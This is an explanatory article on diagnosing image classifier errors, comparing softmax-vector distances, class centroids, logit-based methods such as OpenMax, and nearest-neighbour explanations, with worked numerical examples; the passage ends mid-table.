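# Explaining a neural network's misclassifications by softmax-output similarity and distance from the training data

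## Two reasons why a classifier can be wrong

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class on a fixed list, such as cat, dog or truck. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are layered mathematical functions with adjustable numbers (the weights) that are set by training on many labelled examples. Even a good network makes mistakes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, reported a test error of 4.96% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Engineers usually consider two explanations first for such a mistake: the picture is unlike the training data, or it is an ordinary picture from a class that the network separates badly from another. The two call for different repairs, and a line of research tries to tell them apart using quantities that the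 network computes while making its prediction.

### From image to predicted class

Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture series, sets out the standard sequence. Most of the network's layers form an encoder $E$, which turns the pixels $x$ into a feature vector $z = E(x)$. In one of Dietterich's examples this vector has 384 numbers, each of which reflects some pattern, simple or complicated, that training has made useful for telling the classes apart. For every class $k$ the network also holds a weight vector $w_k$, and it multiplies this with the feature vector to get a raw score, the logit $\ell_k = w_k^\top z$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

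$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\ell_k)}{\sum_{k'} \exp(\ell_{k'})}$$

Suppose a network that classifies photographs as cat, dog or truck outputs the logits 4, 3 and 0 for one photograph. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 20.1 and 1. Dividing each by their total gives the probability vector (0.72, 0.27, 0.01). The network predicts the class with the largest entry, which here is cat.

Converting logits to probabilities keeps the differences between classes but loses the overall level of the scores. Logits of −6, −7 and −10 give exactly the same probabilities as 4, 3 and 0, because a constant added to every logit cancels out of the fraction. The probabilities of the known classes must also sum to 1 whatever the picture shows, so no probability is left for "none of these". And because the exponential grows so fast, a modest lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability. When Hendrycks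 and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%. A high probability means that one class scored well above the others, but it is weak evidence that the picture belongs to any of the known classes. This is one way a confident error (a wrong prediction with a high probability) can arise.

### Unfamiliar input and class confusion

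A pet flap with a camera might use a classifier to open for the household's cat and stay shut for the dog. The classifier was trained on thousands of daylight photographs. One night the camera switches to infrared, the cat appears as a pale shape with two bright eyes, and the classifier outputs "dog". Since nothing in the training data looked like this, the natural explanation is that the input is unfamiliar, meaning that its feature vector lies far from those of the training examples.

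The next afternoon, in good light, the dog curls up in front of the flap with its back to the camera, and the flap opens because the network classifies the dog as a cat. This is class confusion, because the training data contain plenty of curled-up cats and plenty of fluffy dogs, but the network gives the two nearly the same features.

In *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022) sort doubtful inputs using a "confusion density matrix", which records how near an input lies to earlier correct and incorrect predictions, and they propose a remedy for each case. For inputs that do not resemble the training data, they recommend collecting new labelled data from that part of the input space. For inputs near the boundary between classes, they say that fine-tuning the existing network (training it further), possibly with more data, may help. In the pet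 flap example, a few hundred labelled infrared pictures would probably fix the night-time mistake but not the one with the curled-up dog, which requires a network with better features for telling the two animals apart, or more training on the specific pairs it mixes up.

### Out-of-distribution and unfamiliar to the network

Much of the literature discusses inputs like the infrared cat as out-of-distribution (OOD). An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and OOD otherwise. Researchers distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, as with the infrared cat. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the similar example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Under semantic shift, the input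 belongs to a class that is not one of the classifier's classes. If a hedgehog turns up at the flap, the classifier can output only "cat" or "dog", and both are wrong. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, so an input can show both at once, as a hedgehog in infrared would. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work on OOD detection focuses on new classes, and only some of it also counts covariate shift.

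The line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) images is fairly sharp for new classes but not for changes of appearance. For example, in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the CIFAR-10 test images step by step. Their network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, but only 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. The definition of OOD doesn't specify the factor at which the images become OOD.

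A more important difficulty is that an input can be OOD without being unfamiliar to the network. "OOD" describes where an input came from, regardless of the network, whereas familiarity depends on where the input lands among the network's features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and then gave it pictures of dogs, which were OOD by any definition because they were a new class. Training had required features that separate cats from airplanes and trucks, but none that separate cats from dogs. The dogs' feature vectors overlapped heavily with those of the cats, and a score based on distance in feature space was almost useless for picking out the dogs.

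*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) argues that the usual scores for detecting new classes work mainly by registering the absence of familiar features, rather than the presence of new ones. In an experiment with six known CIFAR-10 classes and four held-out ones, a picture of a known class activated about ten features above a chosen threshold, and a picture of a held-out class activated about six. On this account, a new object is detected only to the extent that it fails to activate features the network already has, so an object that shares those features is mistaken for a known class. New categories that closely resemble the training categories therefore tend to produce confident mistakes, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap". *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) suggests that absence is not the only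 usable signal. It reports better detection of new classes when the detector also uses information that the network's small weights would normally suppress.

An input from the training distribution can also lie far from most of the training data if inputs like it are rare. For example, a cat in a veterinary cone might appear only twice in ten thousand training photographs. A third such picture would still be in-distribution, but its feature vector may be far from almost all the others.

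Neither property determines whether the prediction is right. The network of Guérin and colleagues still classified four in five images correctly at brightness factor 2, and it misclassified 6.3% of the unaltered ones. They therefore define a model's scope as the set of inputs that it classifies correctly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) adopts this distinction and the view that OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for detecting errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the term differently. It calls an input out of model scope when the network's internal representation lacks the features that its output depends on, whether or not the prediction is correct.

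### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Papers on the subject often describe the two diagnoses with the older terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty in the label itself, as when a photograph is so blurred that "cat" and "dog" are equally defensible. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little relevant data. Sun and colleagues link unfamiliar inputs to epistemic uncertainty and ambiguous inputs near a class boundary to aleatoric uncertainty.

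Class confusion corresponds only roughly to aleatoric uncertainty. The curled-up dog at the pet flap is not ambiguous, since its owner recognises it at a glance. The network confuses it with a cat because its features are poor. Better training might remove the confusion, so this uncertainty is reducible and therefore epistemic by the usual definition. Class confusion covers both this case and images too blurred for anyone to identify.

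The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the model used for the analysis. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which looks random to anyone who doesn't know the coin's full physical state. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates the same point with two classes that overlap when plotted along a single feature, so aleatoric uncertainty is high. Adding a second feature separates the classes, but the same data points are now scattered across a larger space with more empty regions, so epistemic uncertainty rises.

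Even "too little data" is vague, because it doesn't specify which data are missing. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, builds a small example in which every training input is of type 0 and its label is a fair coin flip, while the label of any type-1 input equals a hidden bit. A learner asked for the label of a type-1 input faces one bit of uncertainty. A million more type-0 examples would not reduce that uncertainty, but one labelled type-1 example would remove it. The field's standard measure, the information that the hidden bit carries about the label, classes all of this uncertainty as epistemic, but the standard definition, uncertainty that disappears with more training data, does not. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into the kind that more of the same data would reduce and the kind that only data from elsewhere would reduce. The preprint's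 example is artificial, but the same problem arises at the pet flap, where another thousand daylight photographs would teach the classifier very little about infrared images. The diagnosis "unfamiliar input" amounts to a claim that the missing data lie elsewhere, which is narrower and more useful to an engineer than calling the uncertainty epistemic.

### Detecting an error and explaining one

Detectors work before anyone knows the true label. They score each input and flag the doubtful ones, so that a person can check them or the system can decline to act. Explanation comes later, when the true label is known and someone wants to find out why the network output "cat" for a dog. The true label gives the explainer more information, but an explanation has to identify what caused the error, whereas a detector only has to rank inputs well.

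The usual measure of that ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, such as an error, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, such as a correct prediction. Suppose two errors have scores of 0.6 and 0.2, and three correct predictions have scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. The error has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the AUROC for telling dogs from the known classes was 0.537, so a random dog looked more distant than a random airplane, cat or truck only about 54% of the time.

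AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold or on how common errors are. This makes it convenient, but it can also make a detector look more useful than it is. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the simplest score available, the largest entry of the probability vector, and treated low values as suspicious. On MNIST, this score reached an AUROC of 0.97 for detecting errors. But only 1.69% of the test digits were errors, and the precision of the alarms (the share of flagged digits that really were errors) was only 48% when averaged over cut-offs that catch more and more of the errors.

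On CIFAR-10, the top softmax probability detected the network's errors on ordinary test images with an AUROC of 0.93, and photographs of scenes from a different dataset with an AUROC of 0.95. Because a low top probability is a fairly good sign of either problem, it cannot show which one a flagged image has.

### Causes outside the two diagnoses

Every input has some distance from the training data and some probability vector, so one of the two diagnoses can always be made to fit an error, even when something else caused it. Dietterich lists four threats to a classifier: inputs near a decision boundary, in a region with noisy labels, in a region with little training data, or from a class missing from the training data. Noisy labels fit neither diagnosis well. If the test label is wrong, the network may have been right. If many training labels are wrong, the network can learn the wrong rule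 even in a region where it has plenty of data.

A network can also misclassify an image because it relies on the background. Dietterich and Guyer blurred the labelled object in each photograph and compared the network's features before and after. This separated the features that respond to the object from those that did not change, some of which may respond only to the background. A network that relies on background features can place a picture of a cat on a dog's blanket among the training pictures of dogs, where it is neither unfamiliar nor near a boundary. Photographs with several objects cause a different problem. Dietterich and Guyer removed them so that each picture had one label, and ignored the classes "person" and "chair" because these so often appeared with other objects. Uncurated data includes such photographs, and if one shows a cat and a dog but is labelled "dog", the output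 "cat" counts as an error even though the photograph does contain a cat.

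## What the full probability vector shows about confused classes

The detector that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016 uses only the largest entry of each probability vector. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on the calibration of neural networks, still discusses it as a reference point alongside newer scores that use more of the vector, such as GEN (generalised entropy). The top probability is useful for ranking predictions but misleading as a literal level of confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that when their networks were wrong, the average top probability was still 86% on MNIST, 80% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

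The top probability also doesn't show which class came second. Suppose the cat, dog and truck network gives photograph A the vector (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and photograph B the vector (0.90, 0.01, 0.09). The top probability is 0.90 for both, but only A's vector suggests that the network is confusing cats with dogs. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score that uses every entry, the divergence of the vector from one with equal probabilities, and its results were close to those of the top probability. That score doesn't depend on which class has which probability, so it is also the same for A and B.

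### Distances between probability vectors

With three classes, the possible probability vectors fill a triangle. A vector at a corner gives one class a probability of 1, a vector halfway along an edge splits the probability evenly between two classes, and the vector at the centre gives all three the same probability. With ten classes, the figure is a simplex with ten corners and nine dimensions. Any two corners are $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$ apart, however many classes there are. If a network confuses two particular classes, the vectors for the images it is unsure about should lie along the edge between those two corners.

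How close two vectors are depends on the distance. The ordinary Euclidean distance adds up squared differences between probabilities, while the Hellinger distance, a common way to compare probability distributions, uses their square roots:

$$d(p,q) = \sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2} \qquad H(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

A third photograph, C, has the vector (0.82, 0.17, 0.01). B and C are both at a Euclidean distance of 0.113 from A, but the network is only a little less certain between cat and dog for C than for A, whereas for B the second most likely class is truck. The Hellinger distance is 0.085 between A and C and 0.200 between A and B, because it gives more weight to a change in a small probability. That probably makes it better for finding out which classes the network mixes up, but it is also more sensitive to tiny entries, which may be mostly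 noise.

### Class centroids and the answer "not known"

Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, use Euclidean distance to decide when a classifier should decline to answer. They run the trained network on its training images, keep those it classifies correctly, and average the probability vectors in each class to get the class centroid. They measure how far a new image's vector lies from each centroid. Each class's threshold is the smallest distance between its centroid and a training example the network got wrong. If the new vector lies at or beyond the threshold, the system answers "not known" and leaves the decision to a person.

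They tried this on MNIST with a small network of about 207,000 weights, and on CIFAR-10 with a Vision Transformer of 86 million weights that had already been trained on millions of other photographs. *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?* (Sikar, Garcez and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives thresholds for the ten digits that range from 0.685 to 0.725. Only 4 of the 9,838 correct MNIST test predictions lay at or beyond the thresholds, and on CIFAR-10 only 4 of 9,873 did. The method appears able to exclude every error while rejecting almost no correct predictions.

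In the 2024 tables, some errors lie as far as 1.40 from "their" centroid. A vector can't be that far from the centroid of the class it predicts, so these are distances to the centroid of the true class, which is unknown when the classifier is in use.

Thresholds of about 0.7 also follow from geometry, whatever the network has learned. If a network misclassifies an image of class $t$, some other class has a probability at least as large as $p_t$. The squared distance to the corner of class $t$ is therefore at least $(1-p_t)^2 + p_t^2$, which is never below ½. Every error, on any dataset, thus lies at least $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$ from the corner of its true class. A correct prediction can be that far away only if its top probability is at most one half, which is rare in an accurate network. The near-perfect separation in the 2024 results therefore provides little information beyond these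 facts.

The 2025 paper reports distance to the predicted class, the quantity a deployed system can compute. The table gives the percentage of images at or beyond each of four distances. The last three rows are for images from other collections, which the researchers converted to the MNIST format and fed to the digit network.

| Images | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, CIFAR-10 network | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
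| MNIST digits, digit network | 0.1 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| Digits from another collection, digit network | 0.7 | 6.9 | 27.6 | 32.2 |
| Handwritten letters, digit network | 2.6 | 17.0 | 53.0 | 61.3 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, digit network | 14.5 | 47.4 | 93.1 | 97.0 |

The network misclassified more than 900 of the 60,000 MNIST training digits, but a threshold of 0.7 would reject only about 75 digits. Sikar and colleagues report that lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.05 raises the ratio of correct to wrong predictions among the accepted MNIST digits from 64:1 to 632:1, or from about 98.5% to 99.8% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the ratio rises from 197:1 to 536:1. At the 0.05 threshold, the system rejects 8.2% of the digits and 1.2% of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

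Many errors still lie close to a centroid. About 55,000 digits are within 0.05 of one, and at a ratio of 632 correct predictions to each error, about 87 of them are misclassified. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 leaves roughly 90 errors out of 250. The network is confident in these errors, and their probability vectors are almost identical to those of thousands of correct predictions, so no threshold on this distance can remove them without also rejecting most of the correct predictions.

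The foreign images show that distance rises for unfamiliar inputs as well as for confused ones. Nearly all the photographs lie more than 0.05 from a digit centroid, but 38.7% of the letters are closer than that. One lower-case "z" lies only 0.009 from the centroid of the digit 2.

### What the distance contains

Sikar and colleagues examine a 6 from the MNIST training set (image 8688) that looks rather like a 5. The network gives it a probability of 0.495 for 6 and 0.491 for 5, so it classifies the digit correctly by a margin of only 0.004. The image's probability vector lies 0.696 from the centroid of 5, 0.697 from the centroid of 6, and about 1.2 from all the others, so choosing the nearest centroid would label it a 5. The researchers suggest that "5 or 6" would be a reasonable answer.

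The disagreement between probability and distance looks like new information, but it comes almost entirely from where the centroids are. Suppose every centroid sat exactly at its corner. The squared distance from a vector $p$ to the corner of class $k$ would be

$$d_k^2 = (1-p_k)^2 + \sum_{i \neq k} p_i^2 = 1 + |p|^2 - 2p_k$$

where $|p|^2$ is the sum of all the squared probabilities. Only the last term depends on $k$, so the nearest corner is always the one with the largest probability, which is the predicted class. For image 8688 the formula gives 0.710 to the corner of 5 and 0.704 to the corner of 6, and the digit is on the correct side.

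The real centroids lie slightly inside the corners because they are averages of outputs that rarely give one class a probability of 1. On MNIST they are between 1.368 and 1.402 apart, compared with 1.414 for the corners. The centroid of 5 lies further inside than that of 6 because the network's outputs for fives are less confident on average. Image 8688 is about 0.014 closer to the centroid of 5 than to the corner for 5, but only about 0.007 closer to the centroid of 6 than to the corner for 6. As a result, the image is nearer to the centroid of 5, although it is nearer to the corner for 6.

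In a related paper, *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix*, Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2024) ran k-means, a clustering algorithm that repeatedly assigns each vector to its nearest centre and recomputes the centres. They started from the class averages, and all but two of the roughly 59,000 correctly classified digits ended up in the expected cluster. The exceptions were both 6s. Image 8688 went to the cluster of 5, and the other went to the cluster of 8. Only the centres of 5, 6 and 8 moved noticeably, by 0.0001 or 0.0002, and Sikar and colleagues suggested that this movement might explain the two exceptions. The exceptions seem to have caused the movement instead. Adding one vector 0.696 away to a cluster of 5,339 fives moves its centre by 0.00013, which matches the shift they report for that class.

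With two classes and centroids at the corners, the distance adds no information to the top probability, $p_{\max}$. The distance to the predicted corner is $\sqrt{2}(1 - p_{\max})$, so both scores rank the images in the same order. With more classes, the distance also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. In a ten-class network with a top probability of 0.60, the distance is 0.566 if the other 0.40 all belongs to one rival class, and 0.422 if the 0.40 is spread evenly over the nine other classes.

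The distance responds to a single strong rival class, the pattern one would expect from class confusion, but it mixes this with the level of confidence. A distance of 0.5 could come from a top probability of 0.65 with one rival, or from 0.53 with the rest spread over the other classes. The distance also doesn't identify the rival, while the full vector does. Neither version of the centroid paper compares the distance with the top probability on the same images. A large difference between the two measures would be surprising on two datasets where the centroids lie so near the corners.

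### When the rival class matters

Class averages are more useful when many classes are similar. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, many of them hard to tell apart. A network often spreads its probability over several similar classes, and the top probability is low because the exact class is hard to determine, "not because the image is unfamiliar". A detector that treats every image with a low top probability as unfamiliar will raise false alarms on such photographs.

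Their main remedy was to score each image by its largest logit instead of its largest probability. In an appendix they also tested KL matching, which compares whole probability vectors. The method averages the probability vectors of all validation images predicted as a given class, right or wrong, into a template for that class. It then scores a new image by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, from the closest template. An ordinary photograph of a class that the network always finds difficult will match that class's template even though its top probability is low. A foreign image may have an equally low top probability but spread the rest over classes that don't usually go together. KL matching predates the centroid papers by several years, although the 2024 paper states that its authors knew of no earlier work that used distance to a softmax centroid as it does.

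On average over several kinds of foreign image, KL matching raised the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.887 on ImageNet, and from 0.760 to 0.858 on Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 classes. The largest logit did about as well, with 0.872 and 0.858, and Hendrycks and colleagues preferred it because it needs no extra data. The pattern of the smaller probabilities therefore seems to help when there are many classes, but a single number taken before the softmax step brings much of the same gain. These results are for detecting foreign images, not errors on familiar ones. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) also points out that KL matching compares every vector with every template, which takes work proportional to the square of the number of classes and becomes prohibitive with tens of thousands of them.

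For errors, the most direct use of the rival's identity comes from Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*. Their score, REL-U, gives every pair of classes $i$ and $j$ a weight $d_{ij}$ and computes

$$s(p) = \sum_i \sum_j d_{ij}\, p_i\, p_j$$

If every pair of different classes has weight 1, this reduces to $1-|p|^2$, an older measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Dadalto and colleagues instead learn the weights from examples where they know whether the network was right. A pair gets a large weight if the network tends to split its probability between those two classes when it is wrong, and zero weight if it does so mainly when it is right.

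With equal weights, photographs A and B both score 0.182. If past errors instead give the cat–dog pair a weight of 1 and the two pairs involving trucks a weight of 0.1, photograph A, where the rival class is dog, scores 0.164, and photograph B, where it is truck, scores 0.034. The same top probability of 0.90 is then much more suspicious for A than for B.

Dadalto and colleagues tested REL-U in 20 combinations of network, dataset and training method. They set each detector to accept 95% of the correct predictions and counted how many errors it also accepted. REL-U accepted the fewest errors in 11 of the 20, including all the networks trained in the standard way. But the AUROC was similar for all the methods, so knowing which pairs of classes the network confuses seems to help at this threshold without changing the overall ranking of predictions much. REL-U also needs a few hundred to a few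 thousand extra labeled examples, some of them errors.

### The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix

A confusion matrix is the usual way to find out which classes a network mixes up. It is a table that counts how often the network assigned images of each true class to each predicted class. A good network makes few errors, so most of the counts are zero, and a zero doesn't show whether two classes are far apart or the test set was too small. Sikar and colleagues try to fill in those zeros with their Misclassification Likelihood Matrix, which uses the distances between probability vectors and centroids.

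For each true class $y$ and each other class $c$, they find the test image of class $y$ whose vector lies closest to the centroid of $c$, and call that distance $D_{y,c}$. They then take the inverse of each distance and divide by the total for the row:

$$L_{y,c} = \frac{1/D_{y,c}}{\sum_{c' \neq y} 1/D_{y,c'}}$$

They applied this to the MNIST test set under twelve distortions, including fog, motion blur, pixelation and several kinds of noise, each at ten levels of strength. With the originals, this made 1,210,000 images. Average accuracy fell from 97.61% at the mildest level to 48.83% at the strongest.

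The entries in each row of the matrix sum to 1, but they aren't probabilities, because each one depends on a single image, the one closest to the centroid of the class it was mistaken for. Suppose one distorted 7 is 0.01 from the centroid of 2, while five hundred others are 0.02 from the centroid of 1. The matrix then gives "7 read as 2" twice the value of "7 read as 1", though the second mistake is five hundred times as common. Adding images can reduce the minimum distances but never increase them, so the entries don't converge to error rates as the test set grows, as they would in a confusion matrix.

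The matrix only partly matched the network's real errors. On the undistorted test set, the network's most frequent mistake was to read a 9 as a 7, but the matrix does not give that pair a high value. Both tables do rank 7 read as 2 as a likely error. Sikar and colleagues attribute the differences to the much larger size of the distorted dataset. That is possible, but the matrix entries don't reflect how many images were misread, which alone could make them disagree with the error counts. They also propose checking whether the same pairs stand out at all ten levels of distortion, which would be useful, but they report only the combined matrix. Until someone runs that check, a confusion matrix computed on the same distorted images would be a safer guide to which digits the network confuses.

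### What the softmax function removes

All of these methods start from the probability vector, which omits the overall level of the logits. Matuszewski and Sintorn (2022), in *Interpreting deep learning output for out-of-distribution detection*, give the example of a four-class network with logits 6, 5, 0 and 1. Logits of −4, −5, −10 and −9 would produce the same vector, but the first set indicates evidence for two classes, while the second may indicate evidence for none. That is close to the difference between a confused input and an unfamiliar one, and no calculation on the probability vector can recover it.

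Softmax also loses information near the corners of the simplex, where most of the vectors are. On MNIST, 91.8% of the training images lie within 0.05 of the centroid of their predicted class, and on CIFAR-10 98.8% do. In a two-class network, logit leads of 10 and 20 give probability vectors less than 0.0001 apart. Two images can therefore have almost identical probability vectors even when their logits are very different.

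OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult (2015) introduced in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, avoids both problems by measuring distances before the softmax step. It starts much like the later centroid method, by averaging the logit vectors of the correctly classified training images in each class. Each average shows a pattern across all the classes. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark usually raises the logits for other sharks and large fish, but not for dogs or baseballs.

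For each class, Bendale and Boult then fit a Weibull distribution, which statisticians use for extreme values, to the distances of the 20 correctly classified training images farthest from the class average. The distribution converts a new image's distance from that average into the probability that the image is an outlier for the class. OpenMax uses these probabilities to lower the logits of the ten highest-scoring classes and adds the amount removed to an extra class, "unknown". It rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is too low.

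The test of OpenMax used a network trained on ImageNet and 80,000 images: 50,000 ordinary photographs, 15,000 images from classes the network had never seen, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which other researchers had made to get high probabilities while looking like nothing recognisable. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than the top softmax probability with its best threshold, a gain of about 4.3 percentage points. Fooling images were easier to reject than images from unseen classes, because whoever makes one raises the logit of the target class but usually not those of related classes. A new kind of shark produces much the same pattern of logits as the known sharks, so OpenMax will probably accept it as a known class.

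Bendale and Boult also noticed that OpenMax often rejected ordinary photographs that the network had misclassified, especially those with several objects. The network scored "jeep" highest for one photograph labelled as an agama (a lizard). When they cropped the picture around each object, the network recognised both. The rejection was justified, but the problem was that the picture contained two objects, not that an object was unfamiliar or that the network separates the two classes badly.

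Matuszewski and Sintorn use the logits to separate the two diagnoses explicitly. They trained a network on electron microscope images of 14 kinds of virus and held back eight other kinds. For each class, they compared the logits for images in the class with the logits for all other images. The average logit for images in the class ranged from 37.6 for Ebola to 77.7 for papilloma, so the same value can be strong support for one virus and weak support for another. They fitted a normal curve to each group and used the curves to turn every logit into a score between −1 and 1, where a positive score means that the image looks like a member of that class.

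The pattern of the scores suggests the kind of doubt. If one class has a high score and all the others are negative, the system accepts the prediction. If one score is high and another is weakly positive, the system warns that it may have confused the two classes. If several scores are high, the evidence conflicts and a person has to look at the image. If no score is positive, the image is probably an outlier.

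As a detector, the new score did no better than the top probability. The average of the accuracy on known viruses and the detection rate for new ones was 0.746 with the new score and 0.749 with the top probability. Matuszewski and Sintorn see the score's value in the explanation that comes with each alarm, but their tests counted alarms for conflicting evidence and for outliers in the same way, so we don't know how often the explanation was right. The system also often raised no alarm for the new viruses that most resembled a known class. Even at a strict setting, it classified 53 of the 85 images of pseudocowpox, a virus it had never seen, as the very similar Orf virus.

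## What the network predicts for the nearest training examples

Class centroids and templates reduce thousands of training images to one average per class. An average can't show whether the training data contain anything like one particular curled-up dog, or what the network outputs for the pictures most similar to it. An engineer can find out by looking those pictures up. Bilgin and Gunestas (2021), in *Explaining Inaccurate Predictions of Models through k-Nearest Neighbors*, propose this procedure for explaining an error:

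1. Take a test image that the network misclassified and compute its feature vector.
2. Find the $k$ training images whose feature vectors lie closest to it (its nearest neighbours).
3. Run those $k$ images through the network.
4. Compare each neighbour's true class and predicted class with those of the test image.

### Why pixel distance fails

Distance between raw pixels is a poor way to find similar pictures. For example, a strip of four pixels with one bright spot at the left end, (1, 0, 0, 0), is 1.41 away from a strip with the same spot at the right end, (0, 0, 0, 1), but only 1 away from a blank strip. By this measure, the original picture is more similar to an empty one than to one with the same object in another place.

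Bilgin and Gunestas compared the two kinds of distance on the first image in the CIFAR-10 test set, which shows a cat. Its three nearest neighbours were a deer and two birds by pixels, and a cat, a deer and another cat by features from inside the network. This is only one image, but the result fits the reason for using features, which is that training makes them respond more to what object a picture shows than to where the object appears.

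But the features come from the same network that made the error. If the network gives a misclassified dog features like those of cats, the dog's neighbours will be cats, even when a person could find much more similar dogs in the training data. To explain the error, we need to know which pictures the network treats alike, and the neighbours show this.

### Five cases

Bilgin and Gunestas sort each neighbour into one of five cases. The table shows these cases for a dog that the cat, dog and truck network misclassifies as a cat.

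| Case | Neighbour's true class | Network's output for the neighbour | Suggested reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | dog | dog | The network fits well here, so the error is unexpected |
| II | dog | cat or truck | The network may fit badly here |
| III | cat or truck | the true class | The neighbour may have disrupted the prediction; if most neighbours are like this, the test image is probably an outlier or near a boundary |
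| IV | cat or truck | wrong, but not "cat" | No clue |
| V | truck | cat | The network treats the test image like its neighbours, and the image may be an outlier in its own class |

Bilgin and Gunestas first tried this on the Iris dataset, which contains four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. A small network trained on two thirds of the flowers misclassified two of the other 50. One was a versicolor that the network classified as a virginica. Of its 11 nearest neighbours, eight were virginicas that the network classified correctly (Case III), two were versicolors that it classified correctly (Case I), and one was a virginica that it classified as a versicolor (Case IV). Since most were in Case III, they concluded that the flower was an outlier or near a boundary. A plot of petal length against petal width shows it close to the boundary between the two species.

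These neighbours are the closest by raw measurements, which is a reasonable way to compare four lengths in centimetres. They therefore show where the flower lies among other flowers, but give no information about the network's features.

The one neighbour in Case IV was the nearest of all 11, though it supposedly gives no clue. The network classified a versicolor as a virginica and the virginica closest to it as a versicolor. Two opposite errors so close together are strong evidence that the network confuses the two classes, probably better evidence than the eight neighbours in Case III.

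For CIFAR-10, Bilgin and Gunestas trained a small image network and used its features to find neighbours. The network misclassified one frog as a deer, and nine of the frog's 11 neighbours fell into Case III. Bilgin and Gunestas write that the network behaved "in harmony with the nearest neighbors", which is how they interpret Case V. That interpretation would suit Case III only if most of the nine were deer, because Case III here includes correctly classified images of any class except frog.

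The network reached 68.61% accuracy on the 10,000 test images, making 3,139 errors. Bilgin and Gunestas took three neighbours for each error, and almost half of all these neighbours were in Case III. They again concluded that the misclassified images were probably outliers or near boundaries.

### What Case III leaves open

"Outlier or near a boundary" combines two diagnoses that an engineer wants to separate. The procedure uses distance only to choose the neighbours, so an infrared image of a cat at the pet flap still has 11 nearest training images, even if all of them are far away. The obvious addition is to check how far away the neighbours are, for example with the distance to the $k$-th neighbour, which is a common familiarity score.

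Misclassified images in general are also likely to have a large share of their neighbours in Case III. If the features come from a late layer, a dog that the network classifies as a cat usually lies among training images that are mostly correctly classified cats, and those neighbours are in Case III whatever caused the error. Bilgin and Gunestas give no figures for correctly classified images, so it isn't clear how far the CIFAR-10 result differs from the normal pattern. It would be even more useful to compare errors on images from a new source with errors between two classes that the network is known to mix up. If both had the same share of neighbours in Case III, that share could not help to choose between the diagnoses.

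Cases II, IV and V can occur only when the network misclassifies a training image, which accurate networks rarely do. The CIFAR-10 network that Sikar and colleagues used made about 250 errors on 50,000 training images, or one in 200. For a network like that, nearly every neighbour falls into Case I or III, and running the neighbours through the network gives almost no information beyond their labels. Taking the neighbours from labelled images held back from training would avoid this problem.

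### What whole probability vectors would add

The five cases use only the predicted class, so a neighbour with a probability of 0.51 for "cat" counts the same as one with 0.99. The invented example below shows what this leaves out. Photographs D, E and F all show dogs that the network classifies as cats. Each vector lists the probabilities for cat, dog and truck, in that order.

| Photograph | Its vector | Three nearest training images | Cases |
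|---|---|---|---|
| D | (0.55, 0.44, 0.01) | dog (0.47, 0.52, 0.01); cat (0.56, 0.43, 0.01); cat (0.53, 0.46, 0.01) | I, III, III |
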